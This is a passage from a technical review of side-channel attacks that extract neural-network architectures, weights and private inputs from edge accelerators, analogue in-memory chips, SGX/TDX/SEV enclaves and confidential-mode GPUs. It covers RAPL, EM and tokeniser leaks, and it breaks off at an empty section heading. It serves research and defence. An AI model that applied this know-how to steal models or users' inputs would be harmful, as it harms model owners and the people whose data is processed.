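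Each of these movements can affect the power draw. Before the calculation starts, the chip loads the weights, and bits flip wherever a new weight replaces a different one. This stage depends only on the weights, so it could leak information about them whatever the input is. Once the weights are loaded, their registers stop switching.

As inputs move across the array, the number of bits that flip depends on how each input differs from the one before it. Every column receives the same sequence, so a wide array repeats these flips many times. Even in an FPGA design with a single unit, Brosch and colleagues found that loading the next input affected the trace more than storing the first product did, and they could not identify the first weight from that product.

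The multipliers and the partial sums depend on both the inputs and the weights. In the example, the lower unit's sum changes from 11 (01011) to 17 (10001), which flips three bits. If its weight were 2 instead of 3, the sum would change from 10 (01010) to 12 (01100), which flips two.

The array also takes time to fill at the start of each block of work and to empty at the end. The layer's size determines how many blocks there are and how long they last, so an observer could learn about that size from the rise and fall of the total power, even if no individual sum is visible.

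### The Edge TPU

The most detailed results from a commercial accelerator concern model architecture. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used EM emissions from an Edge TPU to recover the settings of each layer in 18 published models, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3. These settings included the layer's type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function. Accuracy averaged 99.91%, and the attack recovered 14 of the 18 models without error. In one of the others, it gave 963 units for a fully connected layer that had 965.

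Earlier attacks usually trained a classifier on examples of known architectures, which works poorly on unfamiliar ones. *TPUXtract* considered 5,528 possible settings for each layer. Because a layer's emissions also depend on the layers before it, a classifier would need to cover about 30 million combinations for just two layers. *TPUXtract* instead worked through the model one layer at a time, comparing each layer's emissions with those of candidate layers run on the same device. This took about three hours per layer, or a month for the deepest model, which had 242 layers.

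The observer needed physical access to the device and the ability to run other models on it, but did not need to see the target model's outputs. The accuracy figure also leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the traces did not directly show which two. The researchers assumed that an attacker would guess these connections correctly. They did not try to recover weights.

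Reading single weights from the chip's overall power would be much harder. Google has not published the Edge TPU's internal design, but Kurian and colleagues inferred that it runs at 500 MHz. At that clock rate, a 64 × 64 grid of multipliers would match its advertised speed. If all 4,096 units contributed equally and independently to the power, a single partial sum would have an SNR of about 0.0002. In noise-free simulations, Brosch and colleagues needed an average SNR of at least 0.045 to find a weight. That threshold may not hold for a systolic array, so the comparison is rough.

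The Edge TPU's emissions do depend on the numbers it processes. In *No TPU Left Behind*, the researchers tested this by comparing traces from one repeated input with traces from random inputs:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(variance₁/N₁ + variance₂/N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of traces in the two groups. Analysts usually treat a score above 4.5, in either direction, as evidence of a leak. With 100,000 traces of a small network that read handwritten digits, the score peaked at 155 in the first layer and 312 in the second. These scores show that the leak is easy to detect, but not how much an observer could learn from it. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, and the test does not recover any weights.

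The same study tested a partial remedy for customers, which is to train several versions of each layer, with different weights that do the same job, and have the chip use a random version for each inference. The chip cannot choose between versions with an "if" statement, so it processes all of them and multiplies the unwanted ones by zero. With two versions, the peak score in the second layer fell from 312 to 101, but inference took 3.4 times as long. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152 because its emissions depend mainly on the input, which this method does not protect.

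Eight versions with very different weights brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5, but the first layer's scores still peaked at 42. That test used only 20,000 traces. With 100,000, the same leak would give scores about 2.2 times as high, so the first layer's peak would reach about 94.

Inputs also leak in practice. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed input images from the Edge TPU's EM emissions for several model architectures. They first trained the attack on example traces and used a generative network to produce the images, so the network may have filled in some of the detail, as in the FPGA attacks.

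### Other edge chips and their stand-ins

Studies of another commercial accelerator, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, have also made more progress on architecture than on weights. In *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators* (2021), Treff, Tiemann and colleagues worked on recovering a model's structure from power and EM measurements. They had not yet recovered its weights, partly because it was hard to isolate single operations on such a parallel chip. In a separate EM study of a network with binary weights, Won and colleagues found some correlation between the stick's emissions and the weights, but could not recover all the weights.

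Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI*, describe that result and report their own attack on NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA. NVIDIA builds NVDLA into its Jetson Xavier modules, but they ran the design on an FPGA-based test system. They recovered layer settings of LeNet from power and timing with more than 95% accuracy, but did not try to recover weights or inputs.

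An FPGA prototype has the same logical design as the finished chip and runs the same sequence of layers, so it is reasonable to look there for leaks in the architecture. Its wires, clock speed and energy per bit flip are different, so the number of traces an attack needs on the prototype is a poor guide to the number it would need on the chip. Some attacks would not work on the chip. Gupta and colleagues note that an earlier attack on NVDLA relied on a voltage sensor configured on the same FPGA. An outsider cannot add a sensor to a finished ASIC, although someone involved in its design or manufacture could hide one there.

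Designers can use simulations to look for leaks before they have a chip. In *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024) simulated a small digital in-memory design in a 40 nm manufacturing process. Its memory cells multiply each input bit by a stored weight, and an adder tree next to them adds the results. Mir and colleagues recovered every 4-bit weight from the simulated power draw.

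The simulation had no noise, and the attacker could choose inputs that left only one or two weights active at a time. Even then, weights with the same number of ones in binary, such as 7, 11, 13 and 14, looked nearly alike until the attacker combined them with a known weight. Mir and colleagues expect the differences to survive in noisy measurements but did not test this. Their result is a good reason to protect the adder tree before manufacture, but it does not show how hard the attack would be on a finished chip.

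### Multiplying with currents

Digital accelerators spend much of their energy moving weights from memory to the multipliers. Analogue in-memory computing avoids this by doing the arithmetic where the weights are. In one common type, the memory consists of a grid of tiny resistive devices, and the chip stores each weight as a conductance, which is how easily current flows through a device. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance multiplied by the voltage, and by Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into the same column wire add up:

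column current = Σ conductance × voltage

The grid therefore computes all of a layer's weighted sums in one step. Analogue-to-digital converters then turn the column currents back into numbers.

This changes the way power depends on data. A digital circuit uses most of its dynamic power when bits change, but a resistive grid draws current for as long as the voltage is on:

power in the grid = Σ conductance × voltage²

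Suppose a column has two devices with conductances of 20 and 60 microsiemens, and an input of 1 puts 0.2 volts on a row. If both inputs are 1, the currents are 4 and 12 microamperes, and the column draws 3.2 microwatts. If only the first input is 1, it draws 0.8 microwatts. The power is a weighted sum of the inputs, so an observer does not need to know what the circuit processed just before.

An attacker learns less about any single weight from the total power draw, because it covers every column. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually store positive and negative weights in separate columns and subtract one result from the other. Both columns use energy, so their power draws add.

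Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, simulated a resistive chip of this kind and inferred the full architecture of LeNet from the chip's power consumption. A GPU reuses the same circuits for one layer after another, but this chip kept each layer's weights in separate blocks called tiles. Tiles that started together belonged to the same layer, and convolutional layers ran longer than fully connected ones. The attacker knew the hardware design, controlled the inputs and could measure the power of each of the 23 tiles separately. Measuring individual tiles on a real chip might require opening the package and probing the wires inside.

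*PowerGAN* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), by many of the same researchers, targeted private inputs. It simulated a 28 nm resistive chip running U-Net, a network that marks tumours in brain scans, and reconstructed the scans from the first layer's power consumption, even after adding random noise with a standard deviation equal to 20% of the strongest signal. The attacker did not know the network but could again measure single tiles, and could run other brain scans through the chip. A generative network trained on those scans produced the final images, so the attack may work less well on images unlike its training scans.

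The converters also leak, because the energy they use depends on the number they produce. Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025), in *TraceFormer*, argue that an attacker who controls the inputs could use this to read the stored weights. They measured the power of converters emulated on other hardware and trained a model to infer the converters' outputs from these measurements. They did not measure a fabricated analogue chip, where noise and variation between devices could make the weights harder to read.

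### The first measurement on a fabricated analogue chip

The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) identified the lack of measurements on fabricated chips as an important gap in this research. Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues presented the first such measurement in *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* at DATE 2026, a chip design conference. They tested a 28 nm macro (a self-contained block of circuitry) with 256 rows and 32 columns of 6-bit weights.

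The macro adds products using capacitors rather than by summing currents through resistive devices. Each capacitor starts every step at 0.45 volts. It stays there if the product of an input bit and a weight bit is zero, and otherwise moves to 0.9 volts for +1 or 0 volts for −1. The supply current therefore depends on how many products are nonzero, which depends largely on how many input bits are 1.

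The researchers ran the first layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on a brain scan and reconstructed the scan from the current. The reconstruction's structural similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.71 using the 0.9-volt supply and 0.68 using the 0.45-volt supply. Even knowing the exact share of non-zero input bits at each step would have given only 0.92, because each step covers a small patch of the scan and blurs its pixels together.

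This is in some respects stronger evidence than *PowerGAN*. The chip was real, and Wilhelmstätter and colleagues converted the measurements directly into brightness without a generative network, so the structures in the recovered picture came from the trace. They needed access only to the packaged chip's supply pins, but they also had to know the macro's size and how it processes bits.

The conditions were still favourable. The scores are for a single scan, and the small patches of the first layer left most of the 256 rows with only zeros. A commercial chip might run many macros at once from the same supply, which would mix their currents. The experiment recovered no weights, and because the macro uses capacitors, it does not confirm the simulated results for resistive memory.

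### Data-centre accelerators

There is very little published evidence about the large ASICs that run AI models in data centres, such as Google's cloud TPUs. *TPUXtract* lists 19 earlier side-channel attacks on neural networks. Their targets include microcontrollers, FPGAs, server CPUs and GPUs, but the only finished accelerator ASIC is Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. None of the measurements described above came from a data-centre ASIC.

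That absence doesn't show that these chips are safe. Independent researchers can buy an edge accelerator and take it apart, but they can rarely put a probe beside a chip in someone else's data centre. The makers may have tested their products without publishing the results. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that new types of AI hardware are reaching the market before anyone fully understands their side channels.

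Results from smaller chips allow only a cautious guess about larger ones. More parallel arithmetic should make single weights even harder to find. Lee and colleagues also point out that an attacker would have to recover far more secret data than the 128 or 256 bits of a typical cipher key. Whole layers and types of work may still be visible, as they are on GPUs.

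## Do trusted execution environments stop power leakage?

A data centre's operator can attach a probe to any of its chips. It also controls the operating system and can read the meters built into the hardware. A customer who rents a machine for a private model has to trust the operator unless the hardware can keep the operator out, which is the purpose of trusted execution environments (TEEs). *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists products or plans from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic for running AI inside TEEs.

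A TEE stops other software from reading or changing the protected memory, usually encrypts data that leave the processor, and lets a remote user check which code is running (attestation). None of these protections changes how much energy the work takes. The processor has to decrypt a weight before multiplying by it, and the processor's registers then flip the same bits as they would outside a TEE.

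Chip makers can add separate controls that make a chip's energy meters less precise or switch them off. These controls vary by product and do not affect a probe attached to the power supply.

### Why the host is a stronger observer

The host is the software that runs the machine and shares it among customers. It includes the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides a computer into virtual machines. Oberhuber (2025) explained in a lecture at Graz University of Technology that the restriction Linux placed on RAPL after PLATYPUS did not protect SGX, Intel's older TEE, because an attacker who controls the operating system can undo it. SGX is meant to protect secrets even from such an attacker.

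The host can also make the readings clearer. It controls which programs run, on which cores and when, so it can keep the rest of the processor idle. It can also interrupt a protected program as often as needed. The public research tool SGX-Step uses interrupts to pause an enclave (a protected area in SGX) after each instruction, or to make it attempt the same instruction repeatedly.

As in PLATYPUS, averaging over many repetitions makes up for RAPL's slow readings. Random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 10,000 repetitions reduce it a hundredfold. An ordinary user has to wait for a program to repeat the same step on the same data, but a hostile host can sometimes force it to.

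### Reading ReLU inside an SGX enclave

In *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*, Zhang, Ding and Fei used RAPL from this position to help copy small neural networks running in SGX. They looked for leakage from the ReLU activation function. In oneDNN, Intel's neural-network library, the code that handles a unit's total includes a multiplication only when the total is negative. The energy readings could therefore reveal the total's sign but not its size.

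Zhang and colleagues assumed that, besides having the energy readings, the attacker controlled the operating system, could send the network chosen inputs and see its numerical outputs, and knew its architecture and software library. Only the weights and biases were secret. The attacker calculated them from the outputs, using the energy readings to tell which units were active for each input. Earlier methods that relied on outputs alone needed many more queries to identify the active units.

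Zhang and colleagues could easily tell the two paths apart outside an enclave, but the readings overlapped inside one. The positive path also used more energy than the negative one inside the enclave and less outside it. They attribute this reversal to complex operations in SGX. In their example readings, the difference was about 20 joules in 1,350, or 1.5%.

A single reading gave the wrong result in 10% of negative cases and 7% of positive ones. Averaging three readings cut the error rate to 0.1%, lower than the roughly 1% expected if the noise were independent and normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

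The five-layer network they recovered had only 40 hidden units and 1,110 weights. Recovering it took at most about 2,000 queries, compared with roughly 230,000 for an earlier method that used no side channel. They also recovered LeNet-5, an image classifier with 44,426 parameters, using at most about 120,000 queries. The copy classified all 10,000 test images the same way as the original.

The attack was probably slower than its query count suggests. Each energy reading was about 1,350 joules, which the processor, rated at 65 watts, would take about 20 seconds to use. Three readings for each hidden unit would take about a minute, so reading all 40 units for each of 2,000 queries would take nearly two months.

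The LeNet-5 result is harder to reconcile with these figures. A network of that size calculates about 4,700 ReLU values for each picture, so reading each value three times would take more than three days per query. At that rate, even the lowest reported query count, about 11,000, would take roughly a century. An error rate of 0.1% would also leave about five wrong values per picture. Zhang and colleagues give no running times, and they presumably did not measure every value for every query this way. The experiment is good evidence that ReLU leaks from an enclave, but weaker evidence that an attacker could copy LeNet-5 in practice.

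The processor was a Core i7-7700, a four-core desktop chip from 2017. Intel has since dropped SGX from its consumer processors but still offers it on many Xeon server chips. The Xeons have more cores, and one RAPL reading covers all of them, although a hostile host could keep most of the cores idle.

### What later updates changed

After the PLATYPUS attack, Intel announced a microcode update in *2020.2 IPU* (2020). According to Oberhuber, the update makes the processor estimate the energy it reports from a model of its activity. The estimate hides differences between data values but not between kinds of work, so developers still have to avoid code whose path or running time depends on a secret.

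That distinction matters for ReLU. In oneDNN, a negative total leads to an extra multiplication, which an energy model based on activity may still register. Zhang and colleagues also tested Darknet, whose ReLU runs the same instructions for positive and negative totals. Its leak therefore comes from the data alone, and the microcode is designed to hide such differences. Zhang and colleagues do not report which microcode their processor used, so their results cannot show whether the update stops either attack.

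A remote customer can at least use attestation to check whether a machine has the update. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, explains that attestation can cover the firmware version and patch level as well as the customer's code. The customer can then refuse to send a model to an outdated machine, but attestation cannot detect a probe on the power cable.

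Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a later RAPL vulnerability, from 2024, and a separate one involving single-stepping, the practice of interrupting a protected program after every instruction. Intel released firmware updates for the RAPL vulnerability, according to a notice quoted in Tenable's *CVE-2024-24968*.

### What the makers promise to protect

A threat model defines which attackers and attacks a product is meant to withstand. Most TEE threat models count the host as an attacker, but many exclude some of the side channels a hostile host can observe.

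Spielman, Oswald and colleagues note in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) that SGX does not guarantee protection against timing or memory-access side channels, and that Intel expects developers to write code that avoids them. TDX, Intel's newer TEE, protects a whole virtual machine, but Hornetz and colleagues report that its threat model excludes microarchitectural side channels, which are leaks through shared parts of the processor such as caches. Developers have few practical ways to find out what their programs leak. *SNPeek* (2025) is a toolkit that addresses this problem by measuring leakage from SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX.

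| Platform | What it isolates | Side channels and energy readings |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | Developers must prevent timing and memory-access leaks; microcode hides some differences in energy readings |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Developers must deal with microarchitectural leaks; Intel makes single-stepping harder |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Developers must deal with most side channels; the firmware can freeze RAPL |
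| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the ordinary operating system | Energy meters vary with the chip and board |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | Energy meters vary with the chip and board |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Most of the GPU's memory and its link to a protected virtual machine | Performance counters are off; sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope |

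Forough and colleagues describe Arm's TrustZone as common in phones and edge devices, while Arm's CCA brings protected virtual machines to newer Arm processors. Both separate one area of memory from another, but this doesn't determine whether a chip has an energy meter or who can read it. A phone's ordinary operating system may be able to read the energy used by the whole processor, including energy used for work in the secure world.

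People can also overlook power leakage because they define side channels too narrowly. Forough and colleagues list side-channel resistance among the goals of a secure AI system, but their definition covers timing, caches, buses, page faults and similar signals without mentioning power, so a product could meet that goal and still leak information through its supply current.

### AMD's option to freeze RAPL

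AMD's TEE has gone through three main generations. The original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory, SEV-ES added encryption of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine stopped, and SEV-SNP added protection against tampering with memory. In *PWRLEAK*, Wang, Li and colleagues used RAPL to attack the original SEV. AMD (2023) rated the problem low-severity and noted that the researchers had not tested the later generations. It advised developers to use constant-time code that resists power analysis.

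*PowerHooK* (Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, 2026) also recovered bytes of AES keys from all the later generations, including SEV-SNP. The attacker controlled the hypervisor and could make the processor repeat parts of the protected program through speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether the result is needed. The repetition made the slow energy readings much clearer, and one laboratory test on SEV-SNP needed only 1,320 samples.

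Like PLATYPUS, the experiment targeted encryption keys rather than a neural network. But it shows that RAPL revealed data inside AMD's most protected type of virtual machine even though memory and registers were encrypted.

In its reply, AMD (2026) said that a fully malicious hypervisor was already outside the SEV-ES threat model. For SEV-SNP, it pointed to an option that restricts or disables the host's access to RAPL. The firmware can freeze the energy counters on every core while SEV-SNP is active, and a customer can set a policy that stops a virtual machine from starting unless the host has enabled this, so the customer does not have to trust the host's claim that it has.

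Linux initially let a customer require that RAPL be off but gave the host no way to turn it off, so a virtual machine with that policy always failed to start. Andersen (2026) discussed a patch for this on the Linux kernel mailing list in February and later submitted a revised version. By August, AMD described the option as supported, but a customer still needs a provider whose hardware and software can use it.

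Because the option freezes the counters on all cores, the provider loses RAPL readings for the whole machine, including work outside the protected virtual machines. Freezing the counters also does not hide other signs of power use, such as the changes in clock speed that Gao and colleagues used to recover sequences of layers, though they did not test this against a TEE.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

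Large models run mostly on GPUs, so protecting only the CPU would leave their weights and inputs exposed. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the H100. In this mode, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine on the CPU, encrypts data sent between them and blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory.

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains how confidential mode limits the GPU's own meters. The mode disables performance counters, which developers use to find slow parts of a program, because their readings could also reveal what a customer's program is doing. Servers usually have a small management computer that lets technicians check and repair them remotely. Confidential mode limits what this computer can learn about the GPU to an anonymous "card health" level of detail. Nertney does not say whether card health includes power draw.

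The H100's threat model includes "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records data on the connection between the CPU and the GPU. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of opening the GPU's package to tap the connection between its processor and memory.

A probe around a power cable does not fit neatly into either group. It is much easier to attach than a tap inside the package, but encryption does not stop it because it measures current rather than intercepting data on a bus. None of the protections Nertney describes would smooth the supply current. Maia and colleagues recovered model architectures with access only to a desktop GPU's power cable, and a data-centre operator has that access even when the GPU's software shuts the operator out.

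Gu and colleagues tested how much information the host's software could still read from the GPU in confidential mode. They read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control-register address space. In normal mode, 7.94% returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them revealed something sensitive. They asked NVIDIA why the registers remained readable.

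Gu and colleagues also found a timing leak. Transfers of 4,096 bytes between the CPU and a control processor on the GPU took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate the size of some transfers without decrypting them. They did not use this leak to recover any part of a model.

### Blackwell and the missing power study

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package or the NVLink connections between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes confidential computing on Blackwell systems of up to eight GPUs, using a hardware key for attestation, but does not discuss power leakage.

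Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance of eight Blackwell B200 GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They found that confidential mode restricts detailed timers to prevent timing side channels and turns off tools that trace work on the GPU. They had to measure running times in other ways, which suggests that the restrictions would also hinder a spy using the same tools.

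Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential mode did not increase energy use, and sometimes reduced it because the GPU spent more time waiting for encrypted transfers. The mode added almost no overhead to the arithmetic itself. These results are consistent with the GPU multiplying the same numbers in the same way and encrypting them only at its boundaries. Power traces would therefore probably show much the same activity with the mode on or off, but average energy use cannot establish that, and the study did not examine security.

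Power traces from confidential and normal modes would not be identical. Starting a piece of work on the GPU took about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 microseconds normally. This could change the gaps between layers in a trace, although software can avoid most of the delay by submitting many steps together. It is unclear whether the change would help or hinder an observer.

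No published study appears to have measured power leakage from a GPU in confidential mode. The closest evidence comes from ordinary GPUs. Fu and colleagues tested a partitioned NVIDIA A100, an older model without confidential computing. They found that a program in a container limited to one small part of the GPU could still read the whole GPU's power draw.

Disabling telemetry for confidential computing, as NVIDIA advises, should stop a neighbour from taking this kind of reading. It offers less protection from the operator, who decides which settings to apply and can measure the supply current externally. Testing protection against the operator would require measuring a confidential GPU with both its internal meters and an external probe, because disabling the meters does not block the probe.

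### Leaks through memory access

Even a TEE with no power leakage could reveal a model or its inputs through the memory locations it uses. Encryption hides the contents of these locations but not necessarily which ones the program reads. The host can often detect this because it still manages the machine's memory and shares the processor's caches.

Spielman and colleagues used this kind of leak to recover weights from SGX. Functions such as sigmoid and tanh rely on exponential code that follows different paths for different ranges of input. The researchers identified the path by observing which memory pages the enclave used. They recovered all the first-layer weights and biases of a small 11-input network with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight.

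The attacker controlled the operating system, chose the inputs, and knew the program's code and the network's architecture, but did not need to see the network's outputs. Results for deeper layers were only partial. However, unlike the energy readings of Zhang and colleagues, the memory observations contained no noise. An attacker with the same control over the machine would have little reason to average energy readings for a minute if a memory trace revealed the answer immediately.

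Language models can leak a user's prompt before the GPU starts work. A program called a tokeniser, which typically runs on the CPU, splits the prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of it in memory, so the locations it reads depend on the text. Hornetz and colleagues used this to infer prompts processed inside a TDX virtual machine. With one observation of each prompt, they produced reconstructions that were on average 91.5% similar to the original prompts for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3.

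They explicitly excluded power measurements and physical access from the attack, so turning off every energy meter would have made no difference. They also built a tokeniser whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, with what they considered an acceptable loss of speed. It protects the prompt from this attack during tokenisation, but the model must still process the resulting tokens.

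## How much of a full model has been recovered from power leakage?

Researchers use "extraction" for four outcomes: identifying a model's architecture, recovering some of its weights, building another model that performs similarly, and copying every weight exactly. The evidence is strongest for identifying architectures and weakest for exact copies.

### How close is a copy?

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret et al.) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Suppose the original and its copy each classify 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If their mistakes fall on different pictures, they disagree on 200, so the copy's fidelity is only 80%. A thief who wants a working product needs accuracy, but fidelity is more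 useful for finding inputs that fool the original.

The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, in which the copy's numerical outputs match the original's. The two models can still have different weights. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's weights and bias doubles its output, and halving the weights that the next layer applies to that output cancels the change.

### What researchers have recovered from real devices

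Researchers have identified architectures on microcontrollers, server CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and Google's Edge TPU, usually by assuming that the target resembled common designs. They have also recovered weights from microcontrollers, FPGAs and edge GPUs, but often very few. A 2024 review by Horváth and colleagues found that most studies demonstrated their method on a single 3 × 3 filter, which has nine weights. Apart from attacks on binary networks, most stopped at the first layer. On edge GPUs, *BarraCUDA* reached the second layer of a much deeper network, and *Kraken* recovered one of two layers.

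In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one of a network's 67 weights from the power draw of a Cortex-M4 microcontroller and did not try to recover the rest. They got all 32 bits of the weight right in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263. The target was the first weight the chip used, so there was no earlier partial sum to work out. The observer also chose the input that the chip multiplied by this weight, and had prepared with 50,000 traces from the same board.

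Some studies have produced working copies, mostly of small networks. Batina and colleagues copied networks running on microcontrollers with almost no loss of accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues reported copying LeNet-5 by combining energy readings with the model's numerical outputs.

Researchers have recovered exact copies of very simple models. *Leaky Nets* recovered every parameter of a two-layer network that read handwritten digits, in fixed-point and binary versions. Recovery of the floating-point version had errors of up to 1%. These attacks relied on code whose running time depended on the weights or data, so the results may not apply to code without that flaw.

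Gongye and colleagues may have come closest to exactly copying a more realistic model. They reported recovering all the parameters of a model on a commercial FPGA accelerator. However, Qaiss and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no attack on an edge device that had recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth and complexity.

### An observer with perfect measurements

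Qaiss and colleagues tested whether extraction stops at early layers because measurements are noisy, a problem that better equipment would solve. They simulated a noise-free observer that knew the architecture and the inputs. For each trace, the observer saw the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of a partial sum for every model weight. Three of the researchers had worked on *BarraCUDA*, so they were partly testing their own approach.

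The simulated attack used CPA to recover one weight at a time, choosing from the half-precision (16-bit floating-point) values between about −5 and 5. It worked through the network in order and used each recovered weight to predict later partial sums. It did not target the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales numbers between layers.

The main target was a trained classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights that sorted small colour images into ten classes. The attack did not recover every weight exactly, even with 150,000 simulated traces. It recovered the first layer perfectly from relatively few traces, and errors in the last layer also disappeared quickly, but several layers in between still contained errors. In the same kind of simulation, an attack recovered a complete AES key from fewer than ten traces.

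A similarly accurate copy was much easier to make. Matching the original's accuracy of 84.45% took about 5,000 traces with Hamming distance and 20,000 with Hamming weight. Inputs designed to fool these copies fooled the original as often as inputs designed with full knowledge of its weights.

Qaiss and colleagues then tried two larger image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, again without noise. The table gives the results with Hamming distance.

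| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces for a similarly accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

How hard a model is to copy seems to depend more on its depth than its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers and could not be copied even with ten times as many traces. Within VGG-11, the attack needed about 500 traces for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues had expected that deeper layers would not need more traces.

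The ResNet-18 attempt also took about 2,400 hours on a GPU, which Qaiss and colleagues valued at more than $5,000. They doubt that their method could scale to large language models such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers. They tested only three image classifiers, so the exact relationship between depth and the number of traces is uncertain.

### Why exact weights are hard to recover

Without noise, the attack can yield a wrong weight only if that weight fits the leakage as well as the right one does. Rounding makes such ties common.

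Half precision stores about three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, the values it can store are about 0.0078 apart, and the chip rounds each result to the nearest one. Suppose a partial sum is 8 and the next input is 0.01. A weight of 0.2 would add 0.002 and a weight of 0.3 would add 0.003, but the sum rounds back to 8 either way, so it doesn't show which weight the chip used. An input of 1 would distinguish these two weights, but not 0.3 from the next value that half precision can store, about 0.3003.

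The problem gets worse as a unit adds more products, because the partial sum tends to grow and the gaps between representable numbers widen as they get larger. Qaiss and colleagues compared correct weights with the closest wrong values. The two gave the same result for about half of the inputs when the weight was second in a sum, and for nearly all inputs when it came late in a long sum. If two values give the same sum 99.99% of the time, only about one in 10,000 traces will distinguish them, and a little noise could hide the difference.

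The data also vary less in deep layers. CPA compares predictions over many inputs, but a classifier gradually discards the differences between them, since thousands of cat pictures should all produce the answer "cat". ReLU also turns many values into zero. If a weight's input is zero in every trace, the weight never changes the partial sum, so the traces contain no information about it. Qaiss and colleagues found such weights in VGG-11's second-to-last layer. Missing these weights does not harm a copy that processes similar pictures, because they do not affect its answers either.

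Tests on untrained networks, such as those in *BarraCUDA*, can be a poor guide to how well an attack works on trained ones. Qaiss and colleagues gave their eight-layer network random weights in two ways. In one version, the numbers in deep layers grew too large for half precision, and in the other they shrank towards zero. With 10,000 traces, the attack recovered no correct weights from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. It got much further into the trained network.

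The sign of a weight can also be ambiguous. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a layer directly after one has no negative inputs. Reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights then reverses the sign of every partial sum but hardly affects the pattern of leakage. In one test, the leakage predictions for the correct and reversed weights had a correlation above 0.998. In the final layer, choosing the reversed weights makes the copy consistently misjudge one class, which is why copies made from 6,000 and 7,000 traces were less accurate than the one made from 5,000.

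### Do small errors ruin a copy?

An early mistake affects the estimates for every later layer, so Mohammadi and colleagues warn that even minor noise can greatly reduce a copy's accuracy.

In 2024, Horváth and colleagues estimated that the variance of the error in the second layer of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, would be 27 times that in the first. They also added random errors to the weights of trained networks and measured the resulting accuracy. To keep MobileNet's accuracy above 77.8%, the correlation between the copied and original weights had to exceed 0.9994. If the errors are independent of the weights, that allows a typical error of only about 3.5% of the spread of the weights. They estimated that the best precision attacks could then achieve was 99.75%, which was too low to keep the accuracy above that level.

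Deeper versions of ResNet were more sensitive to errors than shallower ones, but depth was not the only factor. DenseNet-121 tolerated larger errors than MobileNet, even though it has more than four times as many layers.

This seems to conflict with the accurate copies that Qaiss and colleagues made despite errors in the weights, but the errors may have differed in size. If a half-precision weight is wrong by the smallest possible step, the error is at most about 0.1% of its value, and later rounding often removes its effect. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by a single step, more than 80% of the partial sums returned to their correct values within a few additions. ReLU also removes an error when the correct and incorrect totals are both negative, because it turns both into zero. Convolutional layers tended to spread errors again because each output depends on many inputs.

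Coqueret and colleagues also found that errors in the recovered weights can grow from layer to layer with little effect on the copy's predictions. In their copy of a shortened MobileNet, the largest error rose from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. The copy agreed with the original on 88.4% of pictures. Most of the disagreement came from the final layer, which they had to recover by a less precise method. When they replaced that layer with the original, agreement rose to 99.56%.

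### Adding realistic noise

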